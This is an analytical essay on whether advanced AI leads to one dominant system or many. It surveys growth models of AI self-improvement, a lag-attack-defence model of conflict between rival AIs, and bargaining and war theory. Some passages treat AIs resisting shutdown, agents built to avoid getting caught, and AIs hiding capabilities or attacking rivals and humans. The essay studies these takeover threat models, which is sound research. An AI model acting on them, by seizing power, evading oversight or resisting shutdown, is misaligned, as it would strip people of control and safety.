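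Other writers think this underrates human opposition. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of a gradual slide into disaster include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out serious resistance, although many past movements have blocked or redirected a technology. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause major upheaval, perhaps before the AI arrives.

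This objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect a good ending, because resistance succeeds most easily while the economy and the army still need people. A strike, for example, can't halt production at a fully automated factory. The objection is therefore strongest early on, when many voters may still feel that AI is making them better off.

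### Whether competition favours kindness

A more hopeful reply is that competition produced human kindness. Natural selection was harsh, but it left humans with affection, loyalty and a sense of fairness, because groups whose members helped one another did better. Anger at cheats helped keep cooperation going. Competition need not make everyone alike, either. Plankton compete fiercely for light and nutrients, yet the ocean contains many kinds. When one kind becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it.

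Competing AIs might likewise learn to keep promises, punish cheats and value a good reputation. They would have a head start, since they train on human writing and already understand ideas such as honesty and justice. They might even cooperate better than people do if they could remember every past dealing and inspect one another's code.

Cooperation of this kind develops only when the parties have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, and deal with each other repeatedly in ways that let them recognise and punish a cheat. Human morality may also depend on limited brainpower. People follow a rule such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out in each case whether they would get away with breaking it. An AI that could do so might cooperate only when it benefited. Two AIs with single, opposed goals would also have less to trade than two people with many interests.

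Even if AIs met these conditions with one another, humans might not meet them with AIs. Medieval knights kept codes of honour among themselves but often treated peasants badly. A peaceful society of AIs could likewise treat its own members fairly and be indifferent to everyone else.

Mohseni (2026) models this worry as a bargaining problem in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed, and for humans that could be less than they had before AI existed, because a stronger party can take land and energy from a weaker one. Both sides could therefore accept a peaceful deal that leaves humans worse off than if AI had never been built.

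The model asks when an AI that cares nothing for humans would still leave them better off than before. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI could reach without human help. Let *x̄* be the share of all resources that keeps human workers and institutions running, and let *x*<sub>h</sub> be the share that makes humans as well off as they were before AI. An exchange can leave both sides better off only if

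*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*<sub>h</sub>).

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that humans need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. Suppose also that keeping human workers and institutions running takes a fifth. The AI gains by giving up that fifth only if it would otherwise lose more than a fifth of its output. Once robots can do nearly all the work, it has no reason to give it up. Humans could then keep their standard of living only through a threat, which in this example requires the ability to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce.

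Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. Trade could protect people for much longer if new jobs that only humans can do keep appearing. Mohseni also treats the AIs as a single party in most of the results, which leaves out the chance that some AIs would side with humans against others.

If different kinds of AI coexist and those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, the aligned ones last only while someone reliably penalises the rest. Monitors could do this, as could developers who retire a bad model or customers who stop using it. Aligned AIs could do much of the policing themselves, but they would spend resources on enforcement that their competitors could spend on growth.

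## Growth models of how a small lead becomes dominance

Rivals can restrain a leading AI only while they stay close to it in ability. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether rivals would stay that close. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, so one small project might overtake the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations, which people and firms sell to and copy from one another. A project would have to take part in that exchange to keep up, and would share its gains by doing so.

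Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made another case for gradual change in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have sped up research. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That is still very fast compared with 3% growth, at which doubling takes over 20 years. His forecast also leaves open how far apart competitors would be, because a lead of a few months can make a large difference when progress is smooth but fast.

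### The growth equation

Most economic models of AI research adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technical progress in general. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is

*g* = *δR*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>−*β*</sup>,

where *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

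While humans do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire people and buy equipment. Once AI does it, better software amounts to a larger research staff on the same chips. If *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. Growth then speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β*, slows down if it is smaller, and continues at a constant rate if they are equal. Economists often report the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, which is greater than 1 when growth speeds up and less than 1 when it slows down. This ratio is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far.

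Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the waiting times shrink from two months to 1.5 and then to about 1.1. The equation gives an infinite result by month eight, though in reality progress would reach some physical limit first.

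Software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. At *r* = 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### What happens to a three-month lead

Suppose a follower moves along the same path as the leader but some months behind. If software doubles at a constant rate, the ratio between them stays fixed at

2<sup>lag ÷ doubling time</sup>.

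A three-month lag gives a ratio of about 1.6 if the doubling time is 4.3 months, 8 if it is one month, and about 8,000 if it is one week. These figures illustrate the formula and do not measure capability. A ratio of 8 means the leader gets eight times as much work from each chip, which might or might not give it much more power.

The 4.3 months come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found in January that this horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 overall, but about every 4.3 months from 2023 onwards. The time horizon differs from *A*, and it grows partly because developers use more chips, so the figure is only a rough guide to the current pace.

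The table shows how the ratio changes when growth is not constant. It uses a smoothed version of the Forethought example. Each project's first doubling takes two months, and the follower automates its research three months after the leader.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Ratio if growth slows | Ratio if growth is steady | Ratio if growth speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
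| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 9 |
| 7.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 109 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 2.8 | undefined |

Accelerating growth briefly turns a modest lead into an enormous one. The leader eventually approaches a physical limit, and a follower that survives until then can catch up. Under slowing growth, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks, although the absolute gap can keep widening. After 24 months in the slowing case, the leader's software is 28 times as good as at the start and the follower's is 23 times as good, a larger difference than at month three.

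A lead of a few months would represent more progress if automated research sped up AI development. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess there is about a 60% chance that automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. If ten years of progress were spread evenly over one year, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at recent rates.

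### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all of AI research, so economists estimate *r* from the years when humans did it. If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. A field whose software quality doubles every year while its research effort doubles every two years has an *r* of 2.

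The estimates Forethought collected range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.4 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4, partly because the measurements leave out new abilities that do not show up as savings in compute. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because the historical gains all came while researchers had growing amounts of hardware for experiments.

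Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate *r* at about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for image recognition. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. But Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models badly specified, and call for experiments instead of more curve fitting.

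Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates how efficiently AI does the research tasks it can already do from the share of research tasks it can do at all. Growth speeds up indefinitely only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, and if only the share of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

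Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for the return on efficiency and 3.45 for the return on capability. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, and they did in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws from the plausible range of inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The efficiency estimate is close to the threshold because AI's efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so a small error in either number could push the estimate below 1. Among the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, 85% led to an explosion, compared with none of the slowest fifth.

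The capability estimate looks safer but depends on the strong assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that humans still do. If some short tasks stay hard because they call for unusual judgement, humans' share of the work would shrink more slowly.

### How strong the loop is today

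In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already helps research enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. They calculate that an acceleration could sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

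The observed gain appears to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the index had risen by 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high.

However, an average can hide a recent change. If the first eight points had each added 3%, the last eight would each have needed to add about 15% to reach a fourfold gain, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the effect is growing. Their result is good evidence that AI progress did not sustain its own acceleration over the whole period, but weak evidence about the next year.

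Evidence on how well AI can do AI research is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Yet GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues report that slightly older models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but solved few complex debugging problems.

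AI may therefore speed up some parts of research long before others, which would produce a spurt of growth and then a stall. Suppose training a model has two stages, each of which uses half the compute. If AI reduced the compute for one stage to almost nothing but could not improve the other, overall efficiency would only double. The leader would then be one doubling ahead, but only until the follower made the same improvement.

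### Whether a shortage of chips would slow it down

AIs doing research that can think of a thousand ideas a day still have to test them, and testing new training methods takes a great deal of compute. A growing AI workforce will keep speeding up progress if careful thought can replace experiments. Otherwise, millions of AI researchers will have to wait for the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which is above 1 if one can readily replace the other and below 1 if each needs the other. A simple model gave 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a serious obstacle. A second model counted experiments at the scale of the largest current systems instead of raw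 compute, and gave −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two models differ because of what happened to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute could replace people. But the largest AI models grew so quickly that full-scale experiments became more expensive, and companies kept paying for them.

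We cannot tell from the data which reading is correct, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was one third of its training compute in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio of research to training compute would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong.

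Researchers can get around the shortage to some extent. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI may also waste fewer experiments than people do. Forethought suggests it could catch bugs before a run starts and stop an experiment as soon as the important result is in. These approaches would help less with methods that work only at the largest scale, because each test would still need a great many chips.

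### Conditions for a runaway lead

Even if *r* is above 1, a small lead becomes dominance only if the leader completes several rounds of improvement, each with a large gain, before the follower completes its first. The time AI takes to double its own ability must therefore be much shorter than the follower's lag. Large training runs can take three months or more. If every improvement needed a new training run, a leader three months ahead would be only one generation ahead.

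Two observations commonly lead people to doubt that these conditions will hold. The first is that a model's prediction error falls only slowly as developers add compute to the same method. This suggests steeply diminishing returns to effort, but it leaves out the gains from research that finds better methods. The second is that the field has needed exponentially growing effort to keep software improving at a steady percentage each year. The equation predicts this pattern for any value of *r* while humans do the research, so the pattern does not show that *r* is below 1. That depends on whether effort or software grows faster.

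The limit set by training time is a stronger objection, though AI might find ways around it. Developers can improve a finished model in much less than three months by training it further on particular skills or giving it better tools and instructions. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In an example from Forethought, a thirtyfold gain could allow a run that takes a third of the time and produces a system ten times larger. An AI that learned continuously as it worked might not need separate runs. But nobody knows how much these methods can improve AI without a new large model, so the time per round is as uncertain as *r*.

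### When the follower is not on the same path

The lead formula assumes that the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same speed and learns nothing from it. In practice, companies read their rivals' papers, hire their staff and train on their models' output, as Hanson's argument would suggest. Suppose the leader's own research adds one doubling to its lead each month, while copying by the follower removes a quarter of the gap, measured in doublings. The lead then settles at four doublings, a ratio of 16, instead of growing forever. If the leader's growth kept accelerating, copying would have to accelerate too to keep the lead from growing.

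Theft could close the gap immediately. Anyone who stole a model's weights (its trained parameters) and had enough chips could run it. If the leader used the model to do its research, the thief could do the same. The original owner would then regain its lead only if it had more chips or better information.

Secrecy has the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders noticing. If a leader kept each model to itself for six months and a follower released its models at once, the follower could appear to be ahead while several months behind. Competitors also can't train on the output of a model they have no access to, so a lead would be most likely to grow when it was hardest for outsiders to see.

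Limits on chips and electricity can stop a leader even if its software is excellent. Some algorithms help only at a very large scale, and Cunningham and colleagues show that if all algorithms were like this, progress would stall once further software gains needed more training compute than was available. A follower with similar hardware could then catch up. New chips and data centres take years to build, and local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips, so its lead could also grow through sales, though more slowly than through software.

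When growth slows down, a head start fades, but a project with more chips keeps its lead for as long as it has more chips. Suppose two projects automate their research on the same day with equally good software, neither copies the other, and one has twice as many chips, so its AI workforce is twice as large from the start. In the basic equation, where chips matter only for running AI researchers, the ratio between their software qualities approaches 2<sup>*r*/(1−*r*)</sup> when *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.7 that ratio is about 5, and because the larger project also has twice the chips to run its software on, it can do about ten times as much work.

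## A conflict model of lag, attack time and defence time

Whether a lead is enough to win depends on how quickly the leader can attack and how quickly its rivals can protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race entirely in terms of time, so an AI's intelligence, chips and money matter only because they change how quickly it can act.

The simplest version has two AIs, a leader and a follower, and four durations:

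- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is free to pursue its goals and able to plan an attack or a defence. This is a narrower sense of "takeoff" than the usual one, because the AI need not be superintelligent by the end.
- Lag time (LT) is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack, meaning any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place.
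- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to put a defence in place.

The leader attacks as soon as it can, the follower defends as soon as it can, and both know which of them is ahead. An attack succeeds if and only if the target has not finished its defence. There is only one round, neither AI learns what the other has chosen, and they cannot make a deal.

The leader's attack comes TT + AT after its takeoff begins, and the follower's defence is ready LT + TT + DT after that same moment. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out, so the leader wins if

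AT < LT + DT.

The follower's defence has to be faster than the leader's attack by at least the length of the lag. If the lag is ten days and an attack takes 12, the follower must complete its defence within two days of finishing its own takeoff. Takeoff time cancels out only because it is the same for both AIs. If the follower copied the leader's methods and finished its takeoff five days faster, the effect would be the same as shortening the lag by five days.

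### From durations to probabilities

Since nobody can yet measure these durations, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one a normal distribution. In one of their examples, if the unit is days, the mean lag is 60, the mean attack time 6 and the mean defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The leader has 57 days to spare on average and is almost certain to win.

In another example, the mean lag is 15 days, the mean attack time 30 and the mean defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. On average, the attack comes 12 days too late. The standard deviation of that margin is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days, so the leader wins about 0.3% of the time. This figure is low because the durations are known quite precisely, and tripling all three standard deviations raises it to about 18%.

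A rougher method only requires judging which of the three times is longest. The leader is sure to win if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack. Someone who expects the lag to last months, the attack to take days and the defence to take half as long as the attack might give a 92% chance that the attack is not the longest. The chance of a unipolar outcome is then at least 92%, and it could be higher because the lag and the defence may add up to more time than the attack even when each is shorter.

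Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attack probably takes less time than defence and less time than the lag. Either condition would make a unipolar outcome likely, although they consider a multipolar outcome safer.

### Slowing both sides down

They suggest that limiting the resources available to AIs could prevent a unipolar outcome. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the follower lags the leader by 51. The leader wins by one day, because the follower's defence isn't ready until day 101 (51 + 50). If scarcity makes both attack and defence take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 days and the follower is ready on day 126 (51 + 75), in time to stop it.

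This remedy has a limit. If scarcity multiplies both times by *k*, the leader wins when

*k*(AT − DT) < LT.

When attack takes longer than defence, a large enough *k* always saves the follower. In the example, any slowdown of more than 2% is enough. But when defence takes at least as long as attack, the left side is never positive, so the leader wins however scarce resources are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this case likely, so by their estimate the remedy would probably fail.

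The example also assumes that scarcity doesn't change the lag. A shortage of chips could delay the follower's development too, and if the lag, attack time and defence time all grew by the same factor, the result would stay the same.

Unfortunately, when *k* is below 1, a fixed lag becomes more valuable as AIs get faster at both attack and defence. In the example where the leader had a 0.3% chance, doubling both speeds would cut the mean attack time to 15 days, while the follower would need 16.5 days, so the leader would usually win.

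### When AIs weigh the risks

A leader that could win might still decide not to attack. Let *V* be the value it places on victory, *F* the value of a failed attack and *N* the value of leaving its rival alone. If it maximises expected value, it attacks when its chance of success is above

(*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*).

With *V* = 100, *N* = 60 and *F* = 50, it attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 20%. If failure is worth 0 because other AIs would retaliate or stop trading with it, the threshold rises to 60%. Making victory less attractive also raises the threshold, to 50% when *V* = 70 and *F* = 50.

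The follower nearly always defends. It loses everything if the leader disables it, whether or not it tried to resist, so defending is usually worth the effort even if it has only a small chance of working.

Letting the two AIs choose their roles changes little. A follower could attack instead of defending, but it would beat a defending leader only if LT + AT < DT, and it would be unprotected while it prepared. A leader could defend instead of attacking, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it rarely would, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. This reasoning holds only if a failed attack does the leader little harm.

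An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to attack. Suppose the lag is six months, an attack takes two months and a defence takes one, with *V* = 100, *N* = 60 and *F* = 0. An AI that is certain it is ahead will attack. An AI that thinks it has an even chance of being ahead expects only 50 from attacking, because an attack from behind would meet a finished defence. That is less than the 60 it gets by not attacking, so it doesn't attack. If failure were worth 50 instead of 0, the same AI would expect 75 and attack. Uncertainty about who is ahead therefore deters attacks best when failure has a low payoff.

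Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI which fears it is behind will want to defend itself. But in this example the leader would attack in month two, and the follower's defence would not be ready until month seven. A follower's defence can succeed only when the leader's attack would have failed against it, so this second effect is weaker than it first appears.

Sole dominance is harder with more than two AIs because the attacker has to beat every rival. If it has an independent 80% chance of beating each one, it has a 33% chance of beating all of them when there are five and an 11% chance when there are ten. It must also divide its resources between the attacks, and each AI has more potential attackers to guard against. But if all the rivals ran the same software, one flaw might disable them all. A leader might also defeat only its most dangerous competitors, which would leave a multipolar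 world with fewer AIs.

### Making attack less attractive

The table lists the interventions that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein derive from these versions of the model. Some of the side effects and limits it lists are also theirs, and others follow from the examples above.

| Intervention | Intended effect | Side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Find and repair an AI's security flaws before its release | Shorter defence time | Also makes it harder for a misaligned AI to overpower humans |
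| Have more AI projects | Shorter lag | Makes it harder to agree not to build dangerous AI, or to detect and disable it |
| Limit AIs' resources | Longer attack time | Gives people more time to coordinate, but fails if defence takes longer than attack |
| Hide AIs' capabilities from one another | Less confident attackers | Can encourage an AI that would otherwise expect to lose |
| Give AIs bounded goals or make them value the future less | Smaller gain from victory | May reduce power-seeking in general |
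| Make failed attacks costly, for example through trade | Higher threshold for attack | Depends on rivals being able to punish an attacker |
| Keep AIs unsure which of them leads | Lower expected gain from attack | Works poorly if failure is cheap |
| Make AIs more varied | A different attack needed for each rival | Creates more opportunities for trade, but one alignment method may not work on all of them |

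Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect changing what AIs believe and value to be more feasible than changing lag, attack time and defence time directly. That seems doubtful for values, because developers who could reliably give an AI a bounded goal would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

Hiding capabilities deters an AI that expects to win, but it could backfire by encouraging an attack from one that expects to lose. In the example with a mean attack time of 30 days, a well-informed leader sees a 0.3% chance of success and leaves its rival alone. The less certain leader, with the tripled standard deviations, sees an 18% chance, which might be enough for it to attack if it would lose little by failing.

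### Chance and repeated attacks

The basic model treats the outcome of an attack as certain once the three durations are known. Economists who study conflict usually make it a matter of probability, with a formula that turns each side's strength into a chance of winning. One version gives the leader a chance of

*C*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup>/(*C*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *C*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*</sup>),

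where *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are the compute that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, and *m* measures how decisive an advantage is.

The speed of takeoff then matters again. If software quality can stand in for compute and *m* = 1, a three-month lag gives the leader a 62% chance when software doubles every 4.3 months, and an 89% chance when it doubles every month. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes a similar point with a takeoff that takes nine months to reach the point where AI mainly improves itself and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its follower reached even the first point. In the basic model, such an advantage has no effect unless it shortens the attack time or lengthens the lag or the defence time.

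Another common formula uses the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of their ratio, and this can reverse the forecast. If growth slows so that the ratio shrinks while the absolute gap widens, the leader's chance of winning falls over time under the ratio formula but rises under the difference formula. Advanced AIs have never fought a war, so there is no direct evidence of which formula fits better.

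The limit to one round is just as important for stability, because a multipolar outcome in this model means only that the follower survived the first attack. In the model, a finished defence protects an AI forever, but real software changes constantly and acquires new flaws. If a leader had a 5% chance each year of finding a way through, it would have a 64% chance of doing so within 20 years.

### Why rational rivals might still fight

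War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so it is puzzling that rational rivals ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two parties dividing $100. They can instead fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than that.

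They may miss such a deal if they disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each demands at least $80, and no split can satisfy both. With these costs, a deal is possible only if their average confidence of winning is at most 70%. They could try to settle the disagreement by sharing information, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to a conflict between AIs and humans. He expects disagreement to be common because AI capabilities are hard to measure and neither side would have past wars to learn from. He recommends better measurement. This is consistent with the earlier proposal, to keep AIs ignorant of one another's abilities, only if the two apply to different situations. Openness helps when rivals can make lasting deals, while secrecy may help when they can't.

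Even rivals who agree about their strength may not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose two of them divide $100 a year for three years, and a war costs each $20 and gives the winner everything from then on. This year either side would win half the time, but from next year one of them would win 90% of the time. For the declining side, war now is worth 0.5 × $300 − $20 = $130. If it waits a year, war will be worth 0.1 × $200 − $20 = $0, so its rival can stop sharing. Even receiving the whole $100 this year would therefore leave it worse off than fighting now. Both would do better by sharing equally every year, which would give each $150, but the rising side can't commit to that.

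In the lag-attack-defence model, a leader that could win now can do so only until the follower's defence is ready. The follower might promise to share its later gains if the leader spares it, but once it was safe it would have no reason to keep the promise. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein stress the opposite problem, that a leader could accept concessions and attack anyway. Repeated dealings may not help, because a party eliminated by the first betrayal cannot retaliate. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace but have no sheriff to stop either from shooting the other in the back.

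A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. If each side would win 75% of the time by attacking first, each would need at least $55 of the $100 to refrain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces preventive wars and first strikes to a common mechanism. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often rules out peace. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they did not reason that war was inevitable, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. Rival AIs might have no such record of peace to reassure them.

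A rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength, as when European states that gained territory let their neighbours make matching gains. A leading AI could hand over chips. But some bargains make the problem worse. Goldstein points out that an agreement to let an AI improve itself would increase its power to break the agreement later.

States might also go to war before any AI is able to fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one of them approaches superintelligence. In the lag-attack-defence model, the follower can do nothing until its own AI is ready, but a government falling behind could bomb the leader's data centres with weapons it already has.

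### Whether attack is faster than defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their view that attack is faster mainly on research about cyberattacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the advantage can change sides as both parties spend more. In their model, the defender's software contains *N* flaws, and attacker and defender each find some of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds *x* flaws, the attacker can expect to have

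*x*(*N* − *x*)/*N*

usable ones. When both search very little, they are unlikely to find the same flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further searching by both sides helps the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the defender repairs whatever it finds. The table also shows what happens if it repairs only half in time.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable if the defender repairs half |
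|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If repairs are slow, better tools for finding flaws keep helping the attacker, however good the tools get. The defender does better if both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think automation might cause. The defender does worse if programmers keep adding new flaws, which the basic model leaves out.

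The pattern does not hold for every weapon. If ten missiles face ten interceptors that each hit 80% of the time, two missiles get through on average. With 100 of each, 20 get through. More spending by both sides then favours the attacker, unless the defender can deploy interceptors densely enough to stop every missile.

Partly strengthening defence could also make wars worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then arm heavily and fight large wars. When attack has a large advantage, wars are frequent but smaller and shorter. Shorter wars would hardly help humans, though, if one of them left a single misaligned AI in control.

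Reports from 2026 suggest that AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws and left defenders less time to repair them. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026) reported in October that forthcoming research by the security firm VulnCheck would show discoveries doubling in a year. Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, but if that share holds steady, they will use about twice as many when discoveries double. A count of discoveries doesn't show how many flaws defenders repaired in time.

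The flaws that AI finds may also be more dangerous. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, describes a Google analysis in which these flaws were more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

Maintainers of open-source software often keep a flaw secret until they have a fix ready, but this secrecy gives defenders less time than it used to. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy warns that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). He reports that his own agents found one "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). This is one person's experience, but website operators have also had to react quickly. EconoTimes reported that some in Europe and elsewhere took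 their sites offline in October because of flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on.

These findings lend some support to the view that attack is currently faster than defence for software that people maintain, but they are weaker evidence about a contest between advanced AIs. Repairs today are often delayed until volunteers write them and thousands of organisations install them, whereas an AI that controlled its own systems could write and install them immediately. An attack in the lag-attack-defence model must also disable a rival permanently. Breaking into a data centre might take hours, but a rival could recover from offline copies of itself kept in several countries, and finding and destroying them all might take months.

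## Whether AI systems evolve like wild or domesticated species

The lag-attack-defence model takes the AIs' aims as given. If no AI wins and many stay in use for years, people will keep copying some systems and dropping others, and the aims that become common may differ from those developers began with. Writers on both sides of this debate accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but they disagree about whether AIs will evolve more like wild or domesticated species.

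### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks (2023) starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He argues that competition between companies and between armies decides which AI systems spread, and that selection usually favours selfish traits, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions, although lions don't know this. In the same sense, an AI that takes over a person's job and leaves them unemployed is selfish even if it has no idea what a person is. This definition is very broad. It also covers combine harvesters, which spread at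 the expense of farm workers, so being selfish in this sense does not show that a system will seek power.

Competition between companies can select for more worrying traits. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI built into a firm's daily operations is also harder to switch off than one that stands apart, so it is more likely to be running years later. AIs that resist shutdown can therefore arise even if nobody sets out to build them.

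Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already reduces safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and language models learned arithmetic and coding from text without anyone teaching them. At each stage developers gained performance and lost some understanding of how the system worked. This is good evidence that developers will give up a safety property to compete, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems are selfish.

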